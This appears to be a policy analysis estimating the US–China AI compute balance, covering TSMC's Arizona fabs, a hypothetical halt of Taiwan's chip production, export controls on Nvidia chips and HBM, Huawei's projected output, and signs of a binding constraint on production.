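TSMC is moving some production to Phoenix. The table combines dates from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026), Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

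| Arizona plant | Process | Stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025, tools due in the second half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Tools due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Not given | Early site work | No date |
| Fifth fab | Not given | TSMC broke ground on December 4, 2026 | No date |
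| TSMC packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | Before 2029 |

TSMC has shown that it can transfer its methods to Arizona. Yields at its first fab there are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*.

The headline totals are much less useful because they include many plants that would open too late even for a three-year takeoff. TSMC has plans for six logic fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona, and in July it announced several more. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 plants in all. At the groundbreaking in December, President Trump put the investment at $365 billion, but TSMC then told Reuters it was still $265 billion, as GeekRadar reports.

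TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometers and newer would eventually be in Arizona. Fabs announced since then may raise that share, but the figure is for the finished site, which will not exist until the 2030s. Even then, most of the newest capacity would be elsewhere, mainly in Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. The think tank doubts that the Arizona plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, citing shortages of labor and water.

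Taiwan's capacity is growing too. TSMC is building the new fab in Tainan and moving some 5-nanometer capacity to 3 nanometers, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). Suppose Taiwan has 95% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity and Arizona has 5%. If Taiwan's capacity grew by 25% a year and Arizona's doubled every year, Taiwan would still have 82% after three years.

Arizona will depend on Taiwan for packaging longer than for wafers. TSMC does not plan to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona until shortly before 2029, so most AI chips that start as Arizona wafers probably still have to go to Taiwan for packaging and then return. Intel's packaging plants are one alternative. The packaging company Amkor may be another, since TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement to use its packaging and testing services, as 赵颖 reports.

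If its chips could be packaged, the first Arizona fab could make a useful number of AI chips in an emergency. Apple says the fab is producing more than 100 million chips for its devices in 2026, according to GeekRadar. If those chips average 50 to 100 square millimeters, their total area equals that of about 6 to 12 million H100 dies, which TSMC makes on a similar process. Large dies waste more of the wafer's edge and are more likely to contain a defect. Halving the number to allow for these losses gives 3 to 6 million H100e a year, or 10–20% of what the industry is likely to deliver in 2026. Apple would have to give up its wafers, and someone would have to supply the HBM.

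Even then, Arizona would not be self-sufficient. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Nvidia's Rubin system relies on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), American chipmakers get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. In a war, China would probably cut off both.

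### What a two-year halt would do to each side's compute

The estimator can estimate the effect of a halt by removing Taiwan's output from the additions in the stock formula. Suppose the halt begins at the end of 2026, when the world has about 50 million H100e. If 72% are in the United States and 10% in China, the two countries start with 36 million and 5 million. Counting chips by location makes sense here because Chinese companies would probably lose access to chips abroad in a crisis.

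Without a halt, the industry's annual output would grow from about 30 million H100e in 2026 to about 72 million in 2027 and 144 million in 2028, assuming it grows 2.4-fold and then doubles. In the simplest case, a halt leaves the United States with no new chips, while China keeps its own production, assumed here to stay at one million H100e a year.

| Case | United States, end of 2028 | China, end of 2028 | Ratio |
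|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, new chips divided as they have been since 2022 (72% and 10%) | 192 million | 27 million | 7 to 1 |
| No halt, US share of new chips rises to 78% and China's falls to 5% | 204 million | 16 million | 13 to 1 |
| Halt, no new chips for the United States | 36 million | 7 million | 5 to 1 |
| Halt, but Arizona supplies 5 million H100e in the second year | 41 million | 7 million | 6 to 1 |

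If new chips would otherwise have kept going to the same places, the United States ends up with 81% less compute than it would have had, and China with 74% less. Both countries' stocks stay near their December 2026 levels, so the United States, which held the most chips then, keeps a large lead.

Whether the halt helps the United States depends on what would have happened otherwise. If China had been about to catch up, perhaps because Washington was going to lift its export controls, a halt would protect the American lead in chips. If the lead had been about to widen to 13 to 1, a halt would hold it at 5 or 6 to 1. The United States would stay ahead in both cases, but in the second the halt would leave China relatively better off.

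China's production might fall too. In its war scenario, Bloomberg Economics assumes that supply chain disruptions leave Chinese manufacturers 30% short of chips. If Huawei and the other Chinese designers also lost 30% of their output, the ratio would be nearly 6 to 1 even without production in Arizona.

The timing of the halt matters as much as its length. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a halt starting on the first day could remove up to 38% of the world's final compute in a six-month takeoff and 94% in a three-year one. A halt starting three months into a six-month takeoff would remove only 21% of the chips sold by the end. Hardly any of the lost chips would have been running by then, because installation takes up to three months.

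Over a longer period, a frozen lead shrinks as chips wear out. About 20 million of the 50 million H100e in the example date from 2025 or earlier. If chips lasted three years, 40% of the stock would be gone by the end of 2028 and the rest a year later. If they lasted six years, most of the stock would still work in 2031.

The lead also depends on who rebuilds first. If China's production started at one million H100e and doubled every year, China would have 36 million after five years, as many as the United States started with. But five years is long enough to bring a new leading-edge fab to full output, so China would catch up only if the United States and its allies failed to rebuild.

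A blockade would probably be shorter than the two-year halt in this example. Bloomberg Economics models a one-year blockade but thinks one side would break or lift it much sooner. If the fabs survived, shipments could resume when the blockade ended, though idle fabs might need months to restart. If a war destroyed the fabs, the halt would probably last longer than two years.

### Which economy would suffer more

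A chip supply shock would hurt China more than the United States by most economy-wide measures. Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks. He modeled a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains by tracing chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

Such tables reveal chips that reach a product indirectly. Suppose a carmaker buys $2 of chips and $20 of electronic modules for every $100 of cars, and chips make up 30% of the modules' value. The cars then contain $8 of chips, four times what the carmaker bought directly. For a whole economy, the calculation adds up every such layer:

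total inputs = (*I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …) × final output = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ × final output

Here *A* is a table of what each industry buys from every other per dollar of its own output, and *I* is the identity matrix, which stands for the final goods. The term in *A* covers direct suppliers, the term in *A*² covers their suppliers, and so on.

The indirect part can be large. *Hidden Exposure* (2023), a paper discussed at a Brookings Institution conference, used this kind of analysis and found that American manufacturers rely on China far more than standard calculations suggest. The American Enterprise Institute's *How does semiconductor trade work* estimates that US trade data miss around $50 billion of net chip imports because the chips arrive inside other goods.

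Bloomberg Economics also used input-output tables, along with models of trade and financial markets. It assumed that factories cut production in line with their chip supply, because a product that lacks one essential part cannot ship.

| First-year loss of GDP | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year blockade | 8.9% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| War between the United States and China | 11% | 6.6% | 9.6% |

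In the blockade, China's loss is 2.8 times that of the United States, close to Epoch AI's ratio. The two results support each other only partly, because they use similar methods and Bloomberg Economics includes tariffs and a fall in financial markets. In the war, the ratio drops to 1.7. One reason is that China, which has 32% of the world's capacity for older types of chips, stops exporting its own chips.

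Bloomberg Economics puts the world's first-year loss from a war over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion. That could be too low, because the model omits the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets and may understate a crash in AI stocks. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15% of its GDP. But stockpiles could reduce the loss.

None of these figures measures the loss of AI compute. Input-output tables weight chips by the production that depends on them, so a cheap chip counts for a lot if a car can't be finished without it. An AI chip is a capital good that provides computing for years, and most of what its owner would lose without it falls outside the first year's GDP. China's exposure is high mainly because it has many factories that put chips into phones, cars and machinery.

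For AI chips, the comparison is reversed. If new chips would otherwise have been divided as they have been since 2022, the United States loses about 156 million H100e in the two-year halt and China loses about 20 million. The 2.7 ratio is therefore evidence about how much economic pain each government would have to accept, but an estimator who used it to measure the AI race would get the direction wrong.

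Neither government would have good ways to limit that pain quickly. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise, run by the research institute RAND, in which US officials and representatives of chip-using industries had to respond to a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. The United States never gained an advantage, whether unification was peaceful or contested, and most players had not known how long it would take to build an alternative supply.

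An exercise like this can show which options people find, but it can't give probabilities. This one also predates most of the AI buildout and the first production in Arizona. Its finding about short-term options still seems right, since one 4-nanometer fab without a packaging plant beside it cannot replace Taiwan.

### Does dependence on Taiwan prevent an attack or invite one?

People who think that chips protect Taiwan point to the damage that a halt would do to everyone, including China. Losing 9–11% of GDP in one year would be a severe loss for any government. The United States also has a strong reason to defend an island that supplies nearly all of its AI chips.

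The opposite concern is that a country losing the compute race would have a reason to stop production in Taiwan. It would not need to capture the fabs, since stopping them would keep its rival from pulling further ahead. In the example above, China's disadvantage could be 13-to-1 without a halt and 5-to-1 with one. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry but disrupt China's own chip production less.

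Martin and colleagues accept that the incentive could work either way, depending on which side can better withstand the loss of Taiwan's chip production. Dependence deters China if the United States and its allies are better able to withstand it, but if China is, Beijing could act with less fear that others would interfere. They recommend moving production out of Taiwan quickly, which would make the United States better able to withstand a halt. But Washington might then have less reason to defend the island, because it would no longer need Taiwan's chips.

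Some of the best evidence suggests that chips matter less to Beijing than either argument assumes. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that China's leaders wanted unification long before modern AI and regardless of any economic benefit. It also reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC. The Council reasons that a government planning to seize the fabs would be very unlikely to stop using them.

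That is a good argument against a plan to capture the fabs, but it does not rule out a plan to shut them down. If China no longer bought AI chips from Taiwan, it would lose less from a halt in production. If the rule takes effect, it will weaken deterrence slightly, even if its only purpose is to help Chinese chipmakers.

The case for an attack to stop production also has weaknesses. China would still be behind by about 5 to 1, and it would also face a deep recession and perhaps a war with the United States. Its leaders would have to believe that AI will decide the balance of power and that they cannot keep up any other way. They have some reason to doubt the second point, because Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, seemed to narrow the gap with American ones. Bloomberg Economics considers an invasion unlikely for now, mainly because a failed one would be a catastrophe for the Communist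 Party.

Timing further weakens the motive to stop the fabs. A halt slows a rival most if it comes at least a year before a takeoff ends. In a short takeoff, a government would have to act before the takeoff begins, when leaders are least sure that it is coming. Stopping the fabs once a six-month takeoff is visibly under way would hardly change the outcome. In a slow takeoff, a government that is falling behind has more warning and more to gain from a halt.

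Politics and military strength probably determine most of the risk, and the AI race adds to it mainly if China expects a long takeoff in which it falls steadily further behind. The risk is large enough to include in an estimate. For example, if the chance that a halt begins is 5% in each year, the chance of one during a three-year takeoff is 14%. As with an uncertain takeoff length, reporting the compute totals with and without a halt, and the probability of each, is better than averaging them.

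## Estimate the compute lead under export controls

As long as Taiwan keeps shipping chips, export controls largely determine how many of them reach China. An estimate of the compute lead has to track what the US government allows, what the Chinese government lets in, and what Chinese companies can make themselves, and these can differ widely. In late 2026, the United States allowed sales of a fairly powerful Nvidia chip to China, but hardly any were reaching the country.

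### The rules in December 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has banned sales to China of AI chips at or above the level of Nvidia's 2020 A100, according to *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since extended the controls to HBM, more chipmaking tools and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

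| Route to compute | US rule in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell and newer chips | BIS presumes that it will refuse a license | Smuggling |
| H200-class chips | BIS reviews each application | Legal sales, which have stopped for now |
| Chips in foreign data centers | License above a size threshold, since November 19 | Existing services have 90 days to get a license |
| HBM sold separately | Controls since December 2024 | Old stockpiles and smuggling |
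| Production at TSMC and other foreign fabs | Ban on advanced AI chips for Chinese designers | Front companies, at least in 2024 |
| Chipmaking tools | Ban on the most advanced lithography machines, limits on many other tools | Some older lithography machines and most tools for stacking chips |

The rule for H200s changed in January 2026, when BIS (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse export licenses for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by the width of the numbers it works on. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100's. The B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia planned for China, would not qualify because its TPP would be about 30,000. Sales to China also can't exceed 50% of US shipments, according to Introl's *BIS Export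 Policy Shift*, a vendor's guide to the rule.

Seven months passed before Nvidia delivered any H200 chips to China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, reported the first deliveries in late August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17 the company said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent.

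H200s cost about $40,000 to $55,000 each in 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. At those prices, the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would pay for 44,000 to 60,000 chips. That fits a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000, but it is only about a tenth of the 600,000 H200s that Reuters says are waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia may not have booked the rest as revenue, resellers may have bought them elsewhere, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. It is safer to treat the stockpile as a possible one-time addition than as compute that China already has.

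Chinese regulators are a large part of the reason so few chips have arrived. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the regulators restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. IFP had expected such limits to be short-lived or to shrink, and McGuire thought an earlier refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But the regulators are still restricting imports more than a year after banning purchases of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. An estimator therefore can't assume China will buy every chip Washington allows it to.

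Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, but AI chips and export controls remained in dispute (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump decided to allow H200 sales after a summit in 2025, so another meeting could still reopen sales. Until then, the base case for 2027 is no legal sales of Nvidia's advanced chips.

A much stricter rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a license for AI chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is only about 760 H100s, and linked data centers count as one. Chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil also need licenses, with an exclusion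 for American companies. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

This rule could affect China's compute more than anything that happens to the H200. Rented chips abroad made up more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." Since that penalty applies to later purchases, an operator that has all the chips it needs might keep its Chinese customers without one. An estimate for 2027 should therefore give China's total both with and without rented chips.

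### The lead in stock and the lead in supply

At the end of 2026 the United States has about 36 million H100e on its territory and China about 5 million, a lead of 7 to 1. Nvidia's lead over Huawei in this year's output is larger, at 26 to 1. The two leads differ because China's stock includes Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally or smuggled. The longer the takeoff, the more the lead in output and the number of foreign chips China can still get matter.

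The 26-to-1 ratio compares two companies, so it has to be adjusted to compare two countries. Google, Amazon and other American designers bring American output to about 29 million H100e, but IFP assumes that a quarter of the chips not sold to China go to third countries. Other Chinese designers add perhaps 30% to Huawei's output. With these adjustments, the ratio is about 19 to 1. If smugglers also divert 3% of American-designed chips, roughly the share that Epoch AI's estimate implies for the years through 2025, the United States gained about 21 million H100e in 2026 and China about 2.1 million, a ratio of 10 to 1.

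The 7-to-1 estimate of the lead in stock may therefore be a little low. ChinaTalk estimates that China had 1.8 million H100e on its territory at the end of 2025. Adding 2.1 million gives a total of 3.9 million instead of 5 million, which raises the lead to about 9 to 1. The evidence on Chinese compute is too weak to choose between these figures.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from the supply of memory, because Huawei has had more processor dies than HBM to go with them. McGuire cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI puts the 2025 total much higher, at 800,000, and gets 1.5 million for 2026 by adding up the chips that each source of memory can support:

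| Source of memory | Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese memory other than HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the old stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column splits Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e, counting each Ascend 950 model as half an H100. Foreign memory goes into a third of the chips but supports more than 40% of the computing power. Chinese companies bought most of that memory before the HBM controls began. It was part of a stockpile of more than 10 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Many of the processor dies in earlier 910Cs were also foreign, since Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024. A good part of Huawei's output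 in 2026 therefore depends on old imports that it can't easily replace.

The 950PR avoids the HBM shortage by using memory with 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth. The lower bandwidth is acceptable for processing a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but is a serious handicap for generating an answer.

Chinese HBM comes mainly from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 65–75% of this, that a smaller company called XMC adds a tenth as much, and that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million, so Huawei's share would stay around 1%.

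That estimate also shows how the cause of the gap changes:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total compute lead of about 200 to 1. By 2028, the two ratios are 11 and 9, and the lead is about 100 to 1. Memory supply is by far Huawei's larger problem in 2026, but by 2028 its chips' lower computing power per gigabyte will matter almost as much.

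The performance of Chinese chips is hard to improve because SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, and its next process will fit only about 20% more. Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple the performance of its chips by 2028. Most of that gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which raise the risk that a defect ruins the product. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about 7 times as powerful as Huawei's to about 17.5 times as powerful in 2027.

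More memory alone would not close the gap. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provided, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

The 1% figure is too low as a forecast of Huawei's total future output because it excludes smuggled HBM and chips that use other kinds of memory. If Huawei kept making the 950PR at this year's rate, it would add about 380,000 H100e a year. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips of that kind, though a severe enough shortage could change those plans.

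McGuire reached similar percentages with a different method, multiplying the performance figures in Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans by assumed numbers of chips. In the high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which gives it 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's computing power in those years. In the middle case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and the percentage falls to 1% by 2027.

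McGuire chose one of those assumptions, 800,000 chips for 2025, to be well above public estimates, but it is now Epoch AI's central estimate. A method based on memory can also account for the stockpile running out, whereas McGuire assumes growth that would double Huawei's output just after that happens. But the memory method relies on guesses about smuggling and about how many of CXMT's stacks will work.

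Both results rely on Huawei's own plans for chip performance, so they are not independent, but they are still good evidence that Huawei is far behind. Even if both estimates of Huawei's 2026 output were too low by half, that output would be about 8% of Nvidia's.

### How much policy can change the lead

In October 2025, before the H200 decision, IFP published nine scenarios for how many new chips each country would get in 2026. They follow from a simple formula:

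lead in new chips = 75% × (American output − chips sent to China) ÷ (Chinese output + chips sent to China)

IFP put American output at 6.89 million B300-equivalents (26.1 million H100e) and Chinese output at 167,000. The B300-equivalent is a unit based on Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. With no exports and no smuggling, the lead is 31 to 1 (5.17 million ÷ 167,000).

| Chips sent to China in 2026 | Lead if supply is fixed | Lead if supply can expand |
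|---|---|---|
| None | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| Smuggling of 4% of American output | 11 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| B30A sales equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |
| B30A sales equal to 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Large sales by all American designers | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

When supply is fixed, every chip that goes to China is one fewer for someone else. The fixed-supply column is closer to conditions in 2026, because TSMC's newest production lines and the HBM makers are at full capacity.

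The 31-to-1 figure is a poor baseline because the Chinese supply in its denominator is so small. Smuggling 4% of American output into China more than doubles China's supply and cuts the lead by almost two thirds. Doubling the estimate of Chinese production would halve the lead even if the American figures stayed the same.

The B30A makes such a difference because buyers can largely make up for a limit on each chip's performance by linking more chips. The B30A would have about half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. IFP calculates that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s.

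Counting only new chips exaggerates how fast the balance shifts, since both sides keep the chips they already have. The next table adds 2027 production to the chips installed at the start of the year, 36 million H100e in the United States and 5 million in China. It assumes that the industry makes 72 million H100e, including 1 million from Chinese designers, and that supply is fixed. As in IFP's formula, the United States gets three quarters of the American-designed chips that don't go to China.

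| Policy in 2027 | US additions | Chinese additions | US stock at the end | Chinese stock at the end | Lead in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 53 million | 1 million | 89 million | 6 million | 15 to 1 |
| No sales, 2 million H100e smuggled | 52 million | 3 million | 88 million | 8 million | 11 to 1 |
| Capped sales of 3 million H200s, same smuggling | 50 million | 6 million | 86 million | 11 million | 8 to 1 |
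| Open sales, China buys 26% of Nvidia's output | 45 million | 12 million | 81 million | 17 million | 5 to 1 |
| Open sales, China buys 45% of Nvidia's output | 38 million | 21 million | 74 million | 26 million | 3 to 1 |

The United States stays ahead in every case, with 3 to 15 times as much compute as China at the end of the year. To run as many AI workers as the United States, China would need software 3 to 15 times as efficient.

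Capped sales would leave the lead roughly where it started, because China would gain one new H100e for every eight that the United States gained. The sales would still matter a great deal to China, since three million H200s are three times its assumed production for the year. McGuire calculates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would have exceeded what China could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. American buyers may also lose more than the table shows, because each H200 uses scarce HBM that would support more computing power in a newer chip.

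The second row is the best central case under the rules and trade of December 2026. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, China would end the year with 8.6 million H100e and the lead would be about 10 to 1.

### Pooling chips in one project

In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, and forecast that these shares would stay about the same through 2027. Part of its reasoning was that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and paying about 60% more for each unit of compute than they would have without export controls.

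The forecast of the American share has held up well, since Epoch AI puts 72% of recent compute in the United States. The forecast of the Chinese share is right only if rented chips are counted, which brings ChinaTalk's estimate to 14% of the world's compute. Without rented chips, China's share is 10% or less, and it falls below 7% in the central case for 2027. If the new rule on remote access works, the forecast of a fivefold American lead will be too low.

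The AI Futures Project also pointed out that a national total is a poor guide to the size of the largest single project. American chips are spread among many companies. If China put two thirds of its chips into one national effort, that project would have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company. The American lead between the largest projects would then be at most twofold, even though the national lead is fivefold.

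Pooling could have done even more at the end of 2025. Two thirds of ChinaTalk's total, including rented chips, was 1.9 million H100e, slightly more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using. Without rented chips, it was 1.2 million. The opportunity seems to be shrinking. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold again in 2026, it now has about 6.8 million H100e. Two thirds of the 3.9 to 5 million in China is 2.6 to 3.3 million, less than half of that.

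Pooling the chips would also be difficult. China's stock is a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which need different software, and many of the smuggled chips are in small clusters. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts concentrating its chips in 2026, but deliveries of about 10,000 H200s each to several companies suggest that new chips were still going to separate projects.

Successful pooling would help China train a large model or run experiments near the size of the largest models, which could speed up Chinese AI research. But it would not increase the total number of AI workers China could run, and directing a large industrial sector depends on that total.

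### Could the controls strengthen China?

Critics argue that export controls push China to build the chip industry that the US wants to hold back. A company that can't rely on getting Nvidia chips has to buy from Huawei, and its engineers then find the faults in Huawei's chips and software. Epoch AI thinks that this feedback could improve Huawei's products faster than their specifications suggest, but that the process has barely begun. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

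IFP replies that Huawei's sales are limited by supply rather than demand, and that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington did. Beijing refused to admit most of the H200s that Washington had approved, which supports the second claim. The supply argument is convincing for the next few years but weaker after that, because guaranteed demand gives CXMT and SMIC a reason to invest in plants that will open around 2030.

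For an early takeoff, export controls reduce China's compute even if they help Huawei. Importing three million H200s a year would give China more than three times the compute Huawei produces now. To make up for losing those imports, the controls would have to raise Huawei's output to more than four times what it would otherwise be, and nothing in the projections through 2028 comes close to that.

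The criticism applies less to controls on tools. A ban on lithography machines creates demand for Chinese ones, but it also takes away the means of making advanced chips until the Chinese machines exist. ASML sold its first immersion lithography machines, the type SMIC depends on, in 2003. TSMC began making 7-nanometer chips with much improved versions 15 years later, in 2018. As of October 2025, most Chinese buyers could still buy one older model that can make 7-nanometer chips, and IFP wants to end those sales.

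A second argument is that Huawei can make up for weak chips with larger systems. Its new SuperPoD links 8,192 chips. Every chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can exchange data with the others at full speed, whereas distant chips in a SuperPoD share connections that can become congested. The SuperPoD should work best with models made up of many small "experts," only a few of which handle each token, because the chips then exchange tiny messages.

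Building larger systems helps more when chips are weak than when they are scarce. All the Ascend 950s that Huawei is likely to make in 2026 would fill about 130 SuperPoDs, with a combined rating of some 540,000 H100e. If better networks and software doubled the useful work from each Huawei chip while Nvidia's stayed the same, the 26-to-1 gap in output would still be 13 to 1. At present, adjusting for actual performance would widen the gap. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to perform 60% as well as an H100, although its rating is about 80% of the H100's.

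Huawei looks stronger when output is measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 by this measure, instead of 1%.

The best argument for China's prospects concerns a takeoff in the 2030s, when its larger electricity supply would also matter more. In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. By then Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic inside its Ascend chips, which would fit in more transistors without a better manufacturing process. Huawei is testing the technique on phone chips first. US controls don't cover most of the tools for stacking two layers.

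Even so, 2030 looks too early for parity. Huawei's 2030 output in that case would be about a seventh of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Nvidia also plans to stack logic two years before Huawei does, on a much denser process. If Nvidia's output grew 1.7-fold a year after 2028, the gap in 2030 would be about 19 to 1. If Nvidia kept growing at that rate, Huawei would need about five more years to catch up by tripling its output every year, or 18 by doubling it.

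Controls on chipmaking tools could have their largest effect on that growth rate. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, but perhaps not until the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict and covers key equipment and components. That delay would matter little if a takeoff began in 2028, but it could determine which side has more compute if one began in 2035.

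## Test whether chips or broad industry run short first

More compute raises a country's output only if nothing else runs short first. If factories, robots or electricity run short first, a side with seven times as many chips gains little from the extra ones.

### Three signs of a binding constraint

The binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if there were a little more of it. A jump in an input's price and a queue of buyers suggest that it is the constraint but don't prove it. They are, however, much easier to observe than the effect on output.

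Easing one shortage soon exposes another, as it does between the stages of chip production. The test therefore identifies only the current limit, and an estimator has to repeat it for each later stage of a takeoff.

An input's share of total cost is a poor guide to whether it limits production. In 2021, carmakers left cars worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished for lack of chips that cost a few dollars each. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the industry $210 billion that year.

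### What prices and queues showed in 2026

The rental price of an H100 has risen, although AI chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 30% a year, which would cut the H100's rental price by more than half in three years. The rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 also rose, from about $4.40 an hour in January to $5.04 in mid-March.

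Comparing different kinds of rental price can create false jumps. In mid-October, a transaction index put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an old transaction price with a new advertised one could therefore show a 29% increase even if rental prices hadn't changed.

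Rental prices also can't show whether chips or power are scarce, because the rent covers the chip, electricity, and data center space. Memory prices help separate the two. If power were the main limit, data center owners would have little reason to bid up the price of memory for servers they could not switch on.

DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, according to a Chinese-language news item, 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together, these increases tripled the price. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast that quarterly increases will shrink to 0–5% by the second half of 2027.

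The shortage can continue even if prices rise more slowly. On that path, the average price in 2027 would still be about 60% higher than in 2026. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) also reports that industry sources expect the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Total production is unlikely to fall that far, so the figure probably describes the supply left for ordinary buyers.

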